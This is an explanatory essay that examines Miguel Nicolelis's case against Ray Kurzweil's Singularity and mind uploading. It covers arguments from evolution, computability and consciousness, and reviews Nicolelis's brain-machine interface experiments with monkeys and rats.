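# Miguel Nicolelis against Ray Kurzweil's Singularity and mind uploading: the case made in "Beyond Boundaries"

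## What Kurzweil predicted and what Nicolelis denied

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He also predicts that by about 2045 people will have merged with machines far more intelligent than anyone alive today, a period he calls the Singularity. Miguel Nicolelis is a Brazilian neuroscientist at Duke University who connects the brains of animals and people to machines. In 2011 he wrote that no one would ever copy a human mind into a computer, and in 2013 he dismissed the Singularity as "a bunch of hot air". Both men expect people to absorb machines into themselves, but they disagree about whether a machine can ever do what a human brain does.

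Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person, or an equivalent, goes on living there. Nicolelis and many journalists call this "downloading". The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. A brain-machine interface is less ambitious because the brain stays in the skull and does the thinking. The interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device, such as a cursor or a robot arm, and may send signals back to the brain.

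### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described the Singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is "irreversibly transformed". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already used the term in the 1980s and 1990s for the upheaval that would follow once something smarter than a human existed. Kurzweil put more emphasis on people merging with machines. He wrote that after the Singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, and "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological".

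Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in technology supplies better tools for making the next one. Progress therefore grows exponentially, while most people expect it to grow linearly. He held that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. A simple calculation comes close to his figure. If progress runs at twice the pace of 2000 in the first decade, four times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Almost nine tenths of that falls in the last three decades, so the figure depends mostly on the doubling continuing to the end of the century.

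Kurzweil claimed that information technology advanced faster, with its power doubling about every year, and that the growth rate was rising because cheaper technology attracts more money. From these trends he derived a timetable. The resolution of brain scanners would double every year, which would let scientists reverse engineer the brain by working out its principles of operation well enough to recreate them. Supercomputers would have the raw power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer would have it by 2020. Good software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in a text conversation.

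After that, Kurzweil predicts, the machines will begin to improve themselves. They will be able to read and rewrite their own designs, share what they learn almost instantly, and run millions of times faster than neurons, so each generation will arrive sooner than the last. Meanwhile, billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries will connect living neurons to artificial intelligence. The biological part of a person's intelligence will stay about the same size while the artificial part at least doubles every year, so, he says, the artificial part will eventually predominate.

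Uploading is one step in the progression Kurzweil predicts. He discusses it in "Uploading the Human Brain", the last section of his chapter on reverse engineering. He calls himself a "patternist" and points out that the particles in his brain and body are replaced within weeks, while the pattern they form continues. If a person is that pattern, the person could survive its transfer to other hardware. The philosopher David Chalmers draws a comparable conclusion in a Scientific American article, where he likens someone reconstructed in a computer after death to someone waking from a night's sleep. Whether anybody can build such a copy is a separate question.

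Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity does not require uploading, though. Even if uploading were impossible, his 2045 forecast could still come true, provided that machines became intelligent enough and brains could connect to them. Reverse engineering the brain matters more to his case, because in 2005 he expected the software of machine intelligence to come largely from that work.

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates. He notes that he first gave 2029 for the Turing test in 1999 and repeated it in 2005, and that the 2005 book also put the Singularity at around 2045. He still predicts the merger, in more specific terms. During the 2030s, he says, people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud, and by 2045 they will have extended their minds "many millions-fold". His opening pages give uploading less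 prominence than merging, but the jacket copy still includes the question of who people will become if minds can be "stored and duplicated".

### Nicolelis and "Beyond Boundaries"

Nicolelis's group at Duke had trained monkeys to move computer cursors and distant robots with their brain signals alone, and by 2011 he was among the best-known researchers on brain-machine interfaces. That March, Times Books published *Beyond Boundaries*, his book for general readers. Much of it defends the theory that, as the reviewer for Publishers Weekly summarized it, thought and movement are controlled by large populations of neurons spread across the brain, each taking part in many tasks, rather than by highly specialized regions. The remarks on uploading are part of the book's speculation about the future, which the reviewer for the North Coast Journal, a newspaper, judged to be only a very small part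 of the book.

Scientific American ran an adapted excerpt from the book, *Mind Out of Body* (Nicolelis, 2011), in its February 2011 issue. In it, Nicolelis complains that for three decades peer reviewers had made him cut the speculation from his papers. He then speculates freely, imagining paralyzed people walking in robotic suits, explorers operating machines on other planets by thought, and networks of directly connected brains. Before turning to his research, he briefly argues that "current musings" about downloading or simulating a whole brain in a computer "will never come to pass", and that whatever makes Nelson Mandela such a special human being "will never transfer to a hard drive".

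Nicolelis rules out both moving a person into a computer and simulating an entire brain there, whether or not anyone thinks the simulation is the person. He gives no argument for either claim in the excerpt. He offers Mandela as an example of what would be lost, then moves on to his experiments. He doesn't mention Kurzweil or the Singularity, or say whether machines might one day outthink people.

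He also ends the excerpt by suggesting that future generations might preserve the first-person story of every human life "by transferring our memories to a digital storage medium", which at first sounds like what he has just ruled out. The North Coast Journal's reviewer quotes an even bolder line from the book, about being able to "download the thoughts of one of your forefathers".

These passages are consistent if a record of a mind is different from a mind, which is how the essayist Rick Searle read the book. In *The World Beyond Boundaries*, a review with page references, Searle (2014) reports that Nicolelis expects people to record thoughts and perhaps whole lives, but does not expect the recording to go on having experiences. Searle compares the recording to a piece by Chopin, which is not Chopin himself.

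Searle is also the source for the book's discussion of the Singularity, around page 302. By his account, Nicolelis allows that advanced machines could come to dominate humanity, but considers this a low-probability danger compared with the other catastrophes that threaten the species. According to Searle, Nicolelis also claims that machines may become highly intelligent, but that engineers cannot reproduce specifically human intelligence because it came out of an evolutionary history full of accidents. Searle's summary of the passage does not mention Kurzweil, whose name comes into the review only with the headline of a later news story.

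### The remarks of February 2013

A 2013 news story did far more than *Beyond Boundaries* to establish Nicolelis's reputation as Kurzweil's opponent. Nicolelis spoke in Boston that February at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The subject was in the news because Kurzweil had recently joined Google as a director of engineering and had just published a book on reverse engineering the brain. *The Brain Is Not Computable* (Regalado, 2013) reported Nicolelis's views in MIT Technology Review, with the claim that Kurzweil's Singularity "isn't going to happen" in its subheading.

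Nicolelis rejected the Singularity without qualification, calling it "a bunch of hot air". He said that the brain "is not computable", that engineers will never reproduce it, and that all the computer chips in the world would not create a consciousness. He also said, "Downloads will never happen." Regalado places only that last remark explicitly in the Boston session and does not say where Nicolelis made the others. Regalado adds one sentence of explanation, that the most important features of human consciousness arise from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. Nicolelis himself compares the brain to the stock market, saying that nobody can predict whether the market will rise or fall because nobody can compute it.

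One detail of Regalado's news story misleadingly suggests that Nicolelis denied something he hopes for. Regalado writes that Kurzweil predicts people will download "their thoughts and memories" into computers, and that Nicolelis calls this idea "sheer bunk". Read literally, this means Nicolelis was rejecting his own proposal from two years earlier to put memories into digital storage. Most likely he was talking about minds and Regalado described the idea loosely.

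### Three separate denials

Press accounts of the dispute tend to run together three claims that can be true or false independently:

1. Nobody will ever upload a human mind.
2. No engineering will ever reproduce human intelligence.
3. Machines will never overtake or dominate people.

If uploading is impossible, engineers might still build a humanlike machine without copying a particular person, and if that is impossible too, they might still build a very different sort of machine that beats people at almost everything. Searle makes this last point with an example he half remembers from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the example, building an exact mechanical replica of a living bird might cost as much as a moon program, and nobody needs one because there are 747s. But if engineers can never reproduce human intelligence, uploading is also impossible, since an upload would reproduce one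 human's intelligence.

Nicolelis said "never" to uploading in both 2011 and 2013. On reproducing human intelligence, he moved from a claim about evolutionary history, in Searle's account of the book, to a blanket statement about computation and engineering. The biggest difference is over whether machines will overtake people. According to Searle, he considered this improbable in the book, but in the news story he dismissed the whole Singularity as hot air. Searle, who had come to the book because of the story, found the book "much more nuanced".

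How much Nicolelis meant to deny with "hot air" depends on what he took the Singularity to be. Regalado defines it as the moment when a computer superintelligence emerges and changes the world beyond human comprehension, which is closer to Vinge's idea than to Kurzweil's. If Nicolelis had that definition in mind, he was denying that machines will ever surpass people. But his reasons are all about brains and consciousness, and nothing in the quotations rules out a superintelligent machine that is not conscious and works nothing like a brain. Such a machine would still fit Regalado's definition. There is little evidence that Nicolelis thinks machines cannot surpass people, and the book, on Searle's reading, suggests the opposite.

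Kurzweil warns of serious dangers, including threats to human survival, but he does not forecast that machines will conquer humanity. In 2024 he wrote that AI will become "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. The reviewer of that book for The New Republic likewise took his Singularity to be a strange fusion of two kinds of intelligence, not a murderous computer. Nicolelis had used a nearly interchangeable phrase in 2011, when he wrote that people will assimilate their tools as "further extensions of the self". Regalado acknowledged in passing that Kurzweil, too, predicted the absorption of machines.

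Kurzweil and Nicolelis disagree about whether the biological or the artificial part will end up doing most of the thinking. Kurzweil expects the artificial part to outgrow the biological part until the biological part hardly matters. Nicolelis thinks the machine will remain a tool of the brain, as a ball is for a skilled basketball player. His later warning in Noema that people who rely too much on computers "will begin to resemble our machines" is consistent with this view, since he is mainly worried that brains will become more limited as they adapt to computers, not that computers will surpass them.

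By 2015 Nicolelis had turned the slogan about computability into a formal thesis. Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, interviewed him with Cicurel, a mathematician and philosopher who co-wrote *The Relativistic Brain* with him. Nicolelis and Cicurel concluded that the brain "cannot be simulated by a Turing Machine", the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, and listed 23 predictions that others could use to test their theory. This claim is much easier to examine than the charge of "hot air" because it depends on specific arguments about evolution, mathematics and the physics of neurons.

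## Arguments from evolution and computability

### The tape of life

The case against copying human intelligence in *Beyond Boundaries* starts from an idea of the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some early point and letting it play again. He thought accidents, such as which animals happened to survive a mass extinction, had shaped the history of life so heavily that a replay would produce different species and almost certainly no people. As Searle reports in *The World Beyond Boundaries*, Nicolelis concludes that engineers cannot duplicate human intelligence:

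1. The human brain came out of a long series of evolutionary accidents.
2. Nobody can repeat that series.
3. Therefore, nobody can reproduce the human brain by engineering.

Some biologists think Gould exaggerated the role of accidents, because similar structures, such as eyes, have evolved independently many times. But even if Gould was right, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show that nobody could evolve the human brain a second time, whereas whole brain emulation starts from a brain that already exists. A surveyor with a laser scanner can record a cliff's shape without rerunning the weather that carved it. Likewise, the accidents of evolution and of Nelson Mandela's life left their results in his brain, and a copyist would need only those results.

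By 2015 Nicolelis had an answer to this. He told Kathleen Miles, in an interview for The WorldPost, that computer scientists wrongly imagine that the brain was built from a designer's blueprint. If people did not build a thing, he said, "there is no way you can reverse engineer that thing". *M. Nicolelis e I. Zizek* (Piauí, 2025) quotes a fuller version of the argument from Nicolelis's 2020 book, *The True Creator of Everything*, which distinguishes mechanisms from organisms. He writes that engineers can capture a mechanism in an algorithm and reverse engineer it mainly because it follows a plan, whereas an organism follows no plan and emerges from an immense number of random events, at every level from molecules to the whole animal.

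Taken literally, the claim about reverse engineering is false, because engineers need the technique for things that they did not build and have no plans for. Nicolelis may mean that somebody must once have had a plan, but chemists worked out the structure of insulin, which nobody designed, and learned to make it. His own research is also a partial counterexample. The decoder in a brain-machine interface, a mathematical model that translates neural activity into movement, captures regularities in an organ that nobody designed.

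A related argument is stronger. Designers usually give each part its own job, so an investigator can study the parts one at a time, but evolution need not produce such a division. If each neuron takes part in many tasks, as Nicolelis believes, the brain may not have simple working principles to find. That would be a problem for Kurzweil, who wants to extract such principles and build them into machines. It would matter less for whole brain emulation, which copies the brain's details without requiring an understanding of how they work, though the people doing the copying would still have to know which details matter.

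### Is there a simple recipe?

Kurzweil thinks the principles of the brain's design are fairly simple. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that the human genome, after compression, contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of design information, while describing the state of a mature brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. He concludes that a short set of instructions must produce most of the brain's complexity. His example is the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He says a small number of genes describe a basic pattern of four cell types, which development repeats several billion times with random variations. On this view, anyone who worked out the instructions would not need to replay evolution.

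These figures support building a humanlike mind much more than they support uploading. A person's genome does not contain their memories, and by Kurzweil's own numbers, anyone copying a mind would still have to read an enormous amount of detail specific to that person from the brain itself.

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposed a possible recipe, the "pattern recognition theory of mind." It describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of similar units, each of which recognizes a pattern and passes the result upward. In reading, for example, low-level units recognize strokes, units above them recognize letters, and higher ones recognize words. As evidence, he cited the neocortex's uniform structure and its plasticity, or ability to reorganize itself with experience.

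Reviews of Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* were harsh. In his New Yorker review, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2012) objected that the brain's structure does not by itself show what the brain does. A blog post, *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012), quotes the review's further charge that Kurzweil had really reverse engineered his own companies' software. The New York Review of Books's critic, excerpted in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, also noted that the theory closely resembled Kurzweil's word recognition machines. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing the book for *Science*, began respectfully with Kurzweil's inventions, then turned to his speculations about the merger of mind and machine. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* praised that passage as the best characterization of those speculations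 so far.

Marcus's objection is serious, since similar tissue could in principle carry out many different computations. But it applies only to Kurzweil's theory and gives no reason to think the brain is impossible to engineer. Marcus agrees with Kurzweil that reverse engineering the brain may be the most important project there is. Nicolelis thinks the project is impossible, so he needs an argument that would also refute a better theory than Kurzweil's.

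### Prediction and simulation

Nicolelis's 2013 comparison of the brain to the stock market might supply an argument, but only if we assume that a computer cannot compute what people cannot predict. A short calculation shows that this assumption is false.

Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4x(1−x). Then do the same to the result, and keep going. A schoolchild could carry out each step. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth:

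| Step | Starting from 0.400000 | Starting from 0.400001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.2979 | 0.2988 |
| 15 | 0.1348 | 0.1128 |
| 20 | 0.2625 | 0.9986 |

On average, the gap between the runs roughly doubles at each step until it is as large as the values themselves. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so by step 20 the first run is no use for predicting the second. Yet the rule is computable, because anyone who knows the starting value exactly and keeps enough digits can calculate any step exactly. Forecasts fail because measurements of the starting value are never perfect, and each additional step requires about one more binary digit of accuracy.

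The long-run behavior is much easier to predict. From almost any starting value, the numbers average one half, with about a fifth of them below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. Someone who simulates the rule from a slightly wrong starting value will still get these statistics right, even though the sequence itself will be wrong.

A reasonable standard for an emulation is that it should have the original person's memories and character, and respond in ways that the original might have. If it had to follow the exact course that the original brain would have taken, Nicolelis would almost certainly be right that it can't be done, but that standard is too strict. Had a few molecules in Mandela's brain moved differently one morning, his thoughts might have taken another course that day, and he would still have been Mandela. The average behavior of human beings is too loose a standard, because an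 upload is supposed to be a particular person.

Kurzweil proposed something similar in 2005, in the "Response to Critics" chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He suggested that a copy would be good enough if it differed from the original no more than a person differs from himself a minute earlier. He also pointed out that mathematicians already simulate chaotic systems, including weather and financial markets, without being able to predict them in detail.

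In the WorldPost interview, Nicolelis came close to granting that people can build systems they can't predict. Miles said that people know how to create the Internet and the stock market, and could restart them if both crashed. "Right, you can create a Google," Nicolelis answered, but nobody can predict what he will search for tomorrow. He added that one can know the average of what people search for, but not the second-by-second stream. If people can build such systems without being able to predict them, then unpredictability alone does not stop anyone from building a brain.

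The same calculation also shows a risk for brain emulation. Small errors in the starting value don't change the typical behavior, but small errors in the rule may. If the 4 is changed to 3.83, the numbers usually settle into a repeating cycle of three values. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for its neurons might be just as inaccurate. Real brains keep working despite noise and a constant turnover of molecules, which suggests that they tolerate some error, but experiments would have to determine how much.

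### "The Relativistic Brain"

Kurzweil can treat the brain's complexity as a delay. He estimates that if neurons were a thousand times more complex than his models assumed, computers would reach the brain's capacity about nine years later, and that even a factor of a billion would add only about 24 years. But if the brain is not computable, faster computers would never be enough to simulate it.

*The Relativistic Brain* (2015) gives the detailed defense of this claim. That defense adds to the 2011 case and is not part of Searle's account of *Beyond Boundaries*. The Nicolelis Lab's website presents the later book as an "inaugural manifesto". Nicolelis stated the thesis in the title of a book chapter, *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated* (2018), and defended it again in 2020.

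A problem is computable if a Turing machine can work out the answer step by step. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that some well-defined problems are not computable. One is determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Then a programmer could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

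In the WorldPost interview, Nicolelis explained non-computable functions as "things that cannot be solved analytically", meaning that no neat formula gives the answer. But a problem can lack such a formula and still be computable. No general formula of that kind exists for three bodies orbiting one another, yet computers routinely calculate their orbits. Repeatedly applying the rule 4x(1−x) produces a sequence that does have an exact formula for every step, but its course is still unpredictable in practice.

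Nicolelis has a stronger argument about the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by a definite step-by-step procedure. He told Miles that the thesis was "not meant to be applied to the natural world at all, ever". Turing was analyzing what a person could calculate by following rules, and neither he nor Alonzo Church claimed that every physical process is computable. So the thesis alone doesn't prove that a computer can simulate a brain, or that it can't.

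Kurzweil relies on a "strong" version of the thesis, which he admits is a conjecture. He reasons that brains consist of matter and energy, that matter and energy follow natural laws, that mathematics can describe those laws, and that algorithms can simulate the mathematics to any degree of precision. Nicolelis rejects the last step. He thinks some natural phenomena, including the brain, are not computable.

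The blog post *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016) summarizes the theory behind this. Nicolelis and Cicurel distinguish "Shannon information", which consists of symbols without meaning, from "Gödelian information", which can carry meaning. They hold that a Turing machine handles only the first kind and a brain handles both. Neurons fire in a roughly digital way, but together they also generate continuously varying electromagnetic fields. On this theory, the white matter, the bundles of nerve fibers that connect brain regions, acts as "biological coils" that produce such fields, and the fields in turn influence the neurons. Nicolelis and Cicurel hold that sensation and consciousness emerge from the fields, and that the brain is a "hypercomputer", a device that can do what no Turing machine can.

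For this to rule out emulation, at least three things would have to be true:

- The fields would have to make a real difference to what neurons do. This is plausible to some extent. Kurzweil himself quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Bell on evidence that local electric fields influence how neurons fire together.
- The effect of the fields would have to be impossible to compute even approximately. Being continuous is not enough. A digital computer can't store a number with infinitely many digits, but it can keep as many as the job needs. Brains are noisy, and the noise would swamp any signal in the digits far beyond the decimal point. Engineers routinely use digital computers to simulate electromagnetic fields.
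- The non-computable part would have to matter to thought. If it amounted to random variation, a programmer could substitute random numbers and get the same typical behavior.

No recording of neurons could directly establish the second condition, because any finite record is computable by a program that contains the record and prints it out. Evidence that neurons are non-computable would have to come from physics. It would require a well-tested law that no algorithm can approximate, and signs that neurons use it. Nicolelis and Cicurel have not identified such a law.

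The blog post describes two of their 23 predictions. One is that the biological coils stop working in deep sleep, coma and anesthesia, and the other is that more complex brains have needed more and more white matter. Confirming the first would support a link between the fields and consciousness. The second is weak evidence, because larger brains need more wiring on almost any theory. Neither would show that the fields are non-computable, so even if the theory is right about how consciousness works, a computer could still be able to simulate it. Even Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who call the book elegant in a Brazilian medical journal, write that the theory needs extensive experiments, which might refute it.

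Nicolelis and Cicurel also argue that a brain, unlike a digital computer, has no separation between software and hardware, so nobody can extract the information from the tissue. Kurzweil had already replied to a similar argument from Bell. He noted that some chips have a single algorithm built permanently into their circuits, so their software and hardware are also inseparable, yet a general-purpose computer can reproduce what they do. This shows that inseparability is no barrier in principle, though reading the information out of living tissue may still be extremely hard.

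Nicolelis also cites Kurt Gödel, who he says showed that mathematicians need intuition. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, if a machine can check its proofs, contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. This would distinguish brains from machines only if people could reliably settle questions that no machine can. Kurzweil argues that they can't, using the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find, among all Turing machines of a given size that eventually stop, the one that writes the most 1s. No algorithm solves it for every size, but people can't either, and for the larger sizes they need a computer's help even to follow the calculation.

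### A recording and a person

Nicolelis has one more objection, which would apply even if somebody built a working emulation. He argues that a stored life is not a living person, just as, in Searle's comparison, a piece by Chopin is not Chopin. This is right about recordings, since a score does nothing until a musician plays it, and an archive of memories would be just as inert. But an emulation runs, so it would answer questions, form new memories and perhaps ask not to be switched off. Nicolelis needs more than the Chopin comparison to show that it has no experiences.

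Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough emulation would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices that replace a person's neurons one at a time, each responding to every input exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behavior never changes, and at the end the whole brain is artificial. Consciousness must then have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron or an even smaller part ended a full inner life, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. If it faded, then at some stage the person perhaps saw only in black and white while sincerely describing bright colors, unaware of any change. He finds this nearly as hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness most likely stays.

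A skeptic can accept the strange consequence. Because the devices reproduce all behavior by design, the person would go on reporting vivid colors whether or not any experience remained, so the reports are not evidence of experience. Chalmers relies on a judgment about which possibility is least bizarre, and people who think consciousness is essentially biological will judge differently. He grants that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but argues that consciousness, like being a computer, depends on how a system's parts interact, and that a simulation can preserve this.

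The thought experiment also doesn't rebut the argument in *The Relativistic Brain*. Chalmers assumes that a device can reproduce what each neuron does, and he says that an algorithmic copy would be impossible if neurons worked in a non-computable way. If Nicolelis is right about the physics, the replacement could not begin. If he is wrong, he is left with the Chopin comparison, which does not show that a running emulation would lack experience.

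It is harder to say whether the emulation would be the same person. Chalmers imagines that a scanner uploads Dave without harming him, leaving BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it seems odd that destroying BioDave's body could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this reasoning, destructive uploading kills the person and leaves a digital twin. Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. If replacing one neuron with a device never ends a person's life, and the speed of the process makes no difference, then replacing all the neurons quickly should not end it either. Chalmers leans toward thinking that people would survive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying the destructive kind. His comparison with waking from sleep, in Scientific American, rests on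 the idea that every waking is "a bit like the commencement of a new person", so it makes uploading look safer mainly by casting doubt on ordinary survival.

Kurzweil shares some of Nicolelis's doubt about whether a person would survive being copied. In *The Singularity Is Near* he says that a perfect copy made while he slept would be someone else, "Ray 2", and that if anyone then destroyed the original, "that's the end of me". He worries that gradual replacement might have the same result, but notes that his body already replaces its own material constantly. He leaves the puzzle open and keeps his view that a person is a pattern. He still expects Ray 2 to have Ray's memories and to have his own experiences from then on, whereas Nicolelis thinks nobody will ever make such a copy.

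## Experiments linking brains to machines, and the future Nicolelis drew from them

Nicolelis based his own predictions on his laboratory's experiments with brain-machine interfaces. In the earliest experiments, signals went only from an animal's brain to a machine. Later ones also sent signals into the brain, including signals from another animal's brain.

### From electrodes to a robot arm

In 2003 Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues, in *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates*, described how two rhesus monkeys in Nicolelis's laboratory learned to control a robot arm with their brain activity. Nicolelis writes about one of them, Aurora, in *Beyond Boundaries*. The method had five steps:

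1. Surgeons implanted arrays of fine wires in several areas of the cortex, mostly ones involved in movement. One monkey received 96 wires and the other 320.
2. The wires picked up electrical spikes from single neurons and small clusters of neurons, and a computer counted the spikes in every tenth of a second.
3. For half an hour, the monkey used a hand-held pole to move a cursor to targets on a screen, earning juice for each success. Meanwhile the computer fitted a decoder, which predicted the movements of the monkey's hand from the spike counts.
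4. The researchers then fixed the decoder's settings and let its predictions move the cursor, so the pole no longer mattered. After some training, the predictions also drove a robot arm, and the cursor showed where the robot's hand was.
5. The monkey watched the cursor, saw its mistakes and improved with practice.

The decoder is a weighted sum:

y(t) = b + Σ a(u) x(t − u)

Here y(t) is the quantity to predict at time t, such as the hand's speed to the right, x(t − u) is the list of spike counts from a slightly earlier moment, a(u) is the list of weights for those counts, and b is a constant. The sum covers the ten most recent tenths of a second, so 100 neurons need 1,000 weights. The computer picks the weights that give the smallest errors on the recorded practice, which doesn't require an explanation of why each neuron fires as it does. A neuron that usually fires faster before the hand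 moves right tends to get a positive weight, and one that fires more slowly tends to get a negative weight.

In well-trained monkeys, the decoders accounted for up to 85% of the variation in hand position and 95% in grip force. Every area the team sampled carried some information about every aspect of the movement, and acceptable predictions usually required more than 30 randomly chosen neurons. This fits Nicolelis's theory that large, scattered populations of neurons control movement, but some areas gave better predictions than others. Samples of 33 to 56 neurons in the primary motor cortex accounted for 83% of the variation in grip force, while 64 neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex accounted for only 29%.

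### Incorporation

At first the monkeys kept moving their arms while the decoder controlled the cursor. They soon found they didn't need to, and their arm muscles became inactive. When the researchers added the robot arm, its lag made the monkeys worse at the task, and they needed about seven sessions to recover. When the monkeys' own arms were at rest, 68% of the recorded neurons became less sensitive to the direction of movement and 18% became more sensitive. The remaining sensitivity was mainly to the cursor's movement.

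Carmena and colleagues proposed that the cortex had incorporated the dynamics of the robot arm, and predicted that paralyzed users would come to perceive such a device as part of their own bodies. In the book, Nicolelis extends this idea of incorporation to almost everything people handle. *The World Beyond Boundaries* quotes a passage in which he lists cars, tennis rackets, spatulas and television remote controls.

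The monkey data support only part of this. Neurons adjusted as the animals learned to use a new device, but neurons change when animals learn almost any skill, and a monkey can't report whether a robot arm feels like her own. Nicolelis relies on experiments with people for evidence of that feeling. He writes that by manipulating what people see and touch, experimenters can make them accept "another whole new body" within seconds. So the sense of owning a body is flexible, but this doesn't show that a good cook feels that the spatula is part of her hand.

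### A robot in Kyoto and a kick in São Paulo

In January 2008, a monkey named Idoya, walking on a treadmill in North Carolina, controlled a 200-pound humanoid robot in Kyoto, Japan. The journalist Sandra Blakeslee described the experiment in *Monkey's Thoughts Propel Robot, a Step That May Help Humans*. Idoya had practiced walking upright for two months while electrodes recorded 250 to 300 neurons in the leg area of her brain and a camera tracked her joints. During the experiment, a decoder turned her brain activity into leg movements for the robot, which walked in step with her. She watched its legs on a screen and got treats when its joints moved in time with hers. After an hour, the researchers stopped her treadmill, and the robot kept walking for three more minutes.

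Nicolelis's Japanese partner, Kawato (2008), was more guarded in *Brain controlled robots*. He called the result "locomotion-like movement" and explained that a robot that only copied the monkey's joint angles would fall over, because its body is different. To walk stably, the robot needs its own controller to keep it upright while the monkey decides to walk and sets the pace.

Nicolelis concluded that people will one day explore planets and distant stars through robots that they control by thought. The experiment makes it plausible that the obstacle is signal delay rather than distance itself. Signals between North Carolina and Kyoto took less than a quarter of a second, and Kawato argues that delays of a fraction of a second are short enough for the brain to learn to use the device. A radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon and at least three minutes to reach Mars. A robot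 on Mars would have to operate on its own for minutes at a time, so its operator could assign it tasks but could not control it like their own body.

The Walk Again Project, a research consortium that Nicolelis co-founded, had the nearer goal of building a robotic suit, or exoskeleton, for paralyzed people. In 2011 Nicolelis described a suit that would take commands from tens of thousands of neurons through implanted electrodes and send touch signals back to the cortex. He expected patients to feel the whole suit as part of their bodies within a few weeks. At the opening of the 2014 World Cup in São Paulo, a paraplegic man, Juliano Pinto, kicked a ball in the project's exoskeleton. That suit took its commands from a cap of electrodes on his scalp, which pick up much less detail than implants do. The kick showed that a paralyzed person could set off a robotic movement with brain activity,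 but it fell far short of the book's prediction that patients would "move freely and autonomously around the world".

In 2016 Donati, Nicolelis and colleagues reported in Scientific Reports on eight people with long-standing paralysis from spinal injuries who had trained for a year with brain-machine interfaces, virtual reality and robotic walking devices. All eight regained some sensation and some voluntary muscle control below the injury, and doctors changed the diagnosis of four from complete to incomplete paralysis. The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the brain-machine interface and how much from a year of intensive exercise. Nicolelis had written about liberating the brain from the body, but these patients recovered some use of their own bodies.

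### Infrared light and linked brains

Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, tested whether a device could add a sense. They fitted six rats with head-mounted detectors for infrared light, which rats can't see. Each detector drove electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, and stronger light produced faster pulses. The rats had to find which of three ports emitted infrared light. At first they poked the ports at random and sometimes scratched their faces. After about a month they swept their heads from side to side to locate the source, and their score had risen from 41% to 93%. When the researchers turned off the pulses but left the light on, two rats' score fell from 69% to 8%, mostly because they stopped choosing any port.

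The rats had clearly gained a new source of information, and most of the neurons recorded in that area still responded to the whiskers. Thomson and colleagues could not tell whether the rats consciously experienced a new sense or had just learned what an odd feeling in the whiskers meant. They suggested that the same method could work with magnetic fields or radio waves, which is a modest extension, since a detector can turn either into pulses.

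Also in 2013, Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues linked the brains of two rats (*A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*). The sender pressed whichever of two levers had a light on above it. A computer compared the number of spikes in the sender's motor cortex with a stored average and converted the difference into electrical pulses, many for the right lever and few for the left. Electrodes delivered these pulses to the motor cortex of the receiver, which had no other clue about which lever to press. The receiver chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar task with touch signals, receivers scored 62%, and they did equally well when the sender was in Brazil and the receiver in North Carolina.

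A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog had complained in 2011 that *Beyond Boundaries* gave too little data on how much information such links could carry. The rat results allow a rough estimate. If both levers are equally likely and errors are equally common on both sides, a receiver that is right with probability p gets 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per trial. For p = 0.64, that is about 0.06 bits, so a typical session of 48 trials conveyed about three bits, equivalent to the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Better electrodes could increase this amount, but sharing a thought would require a vastly larger one.

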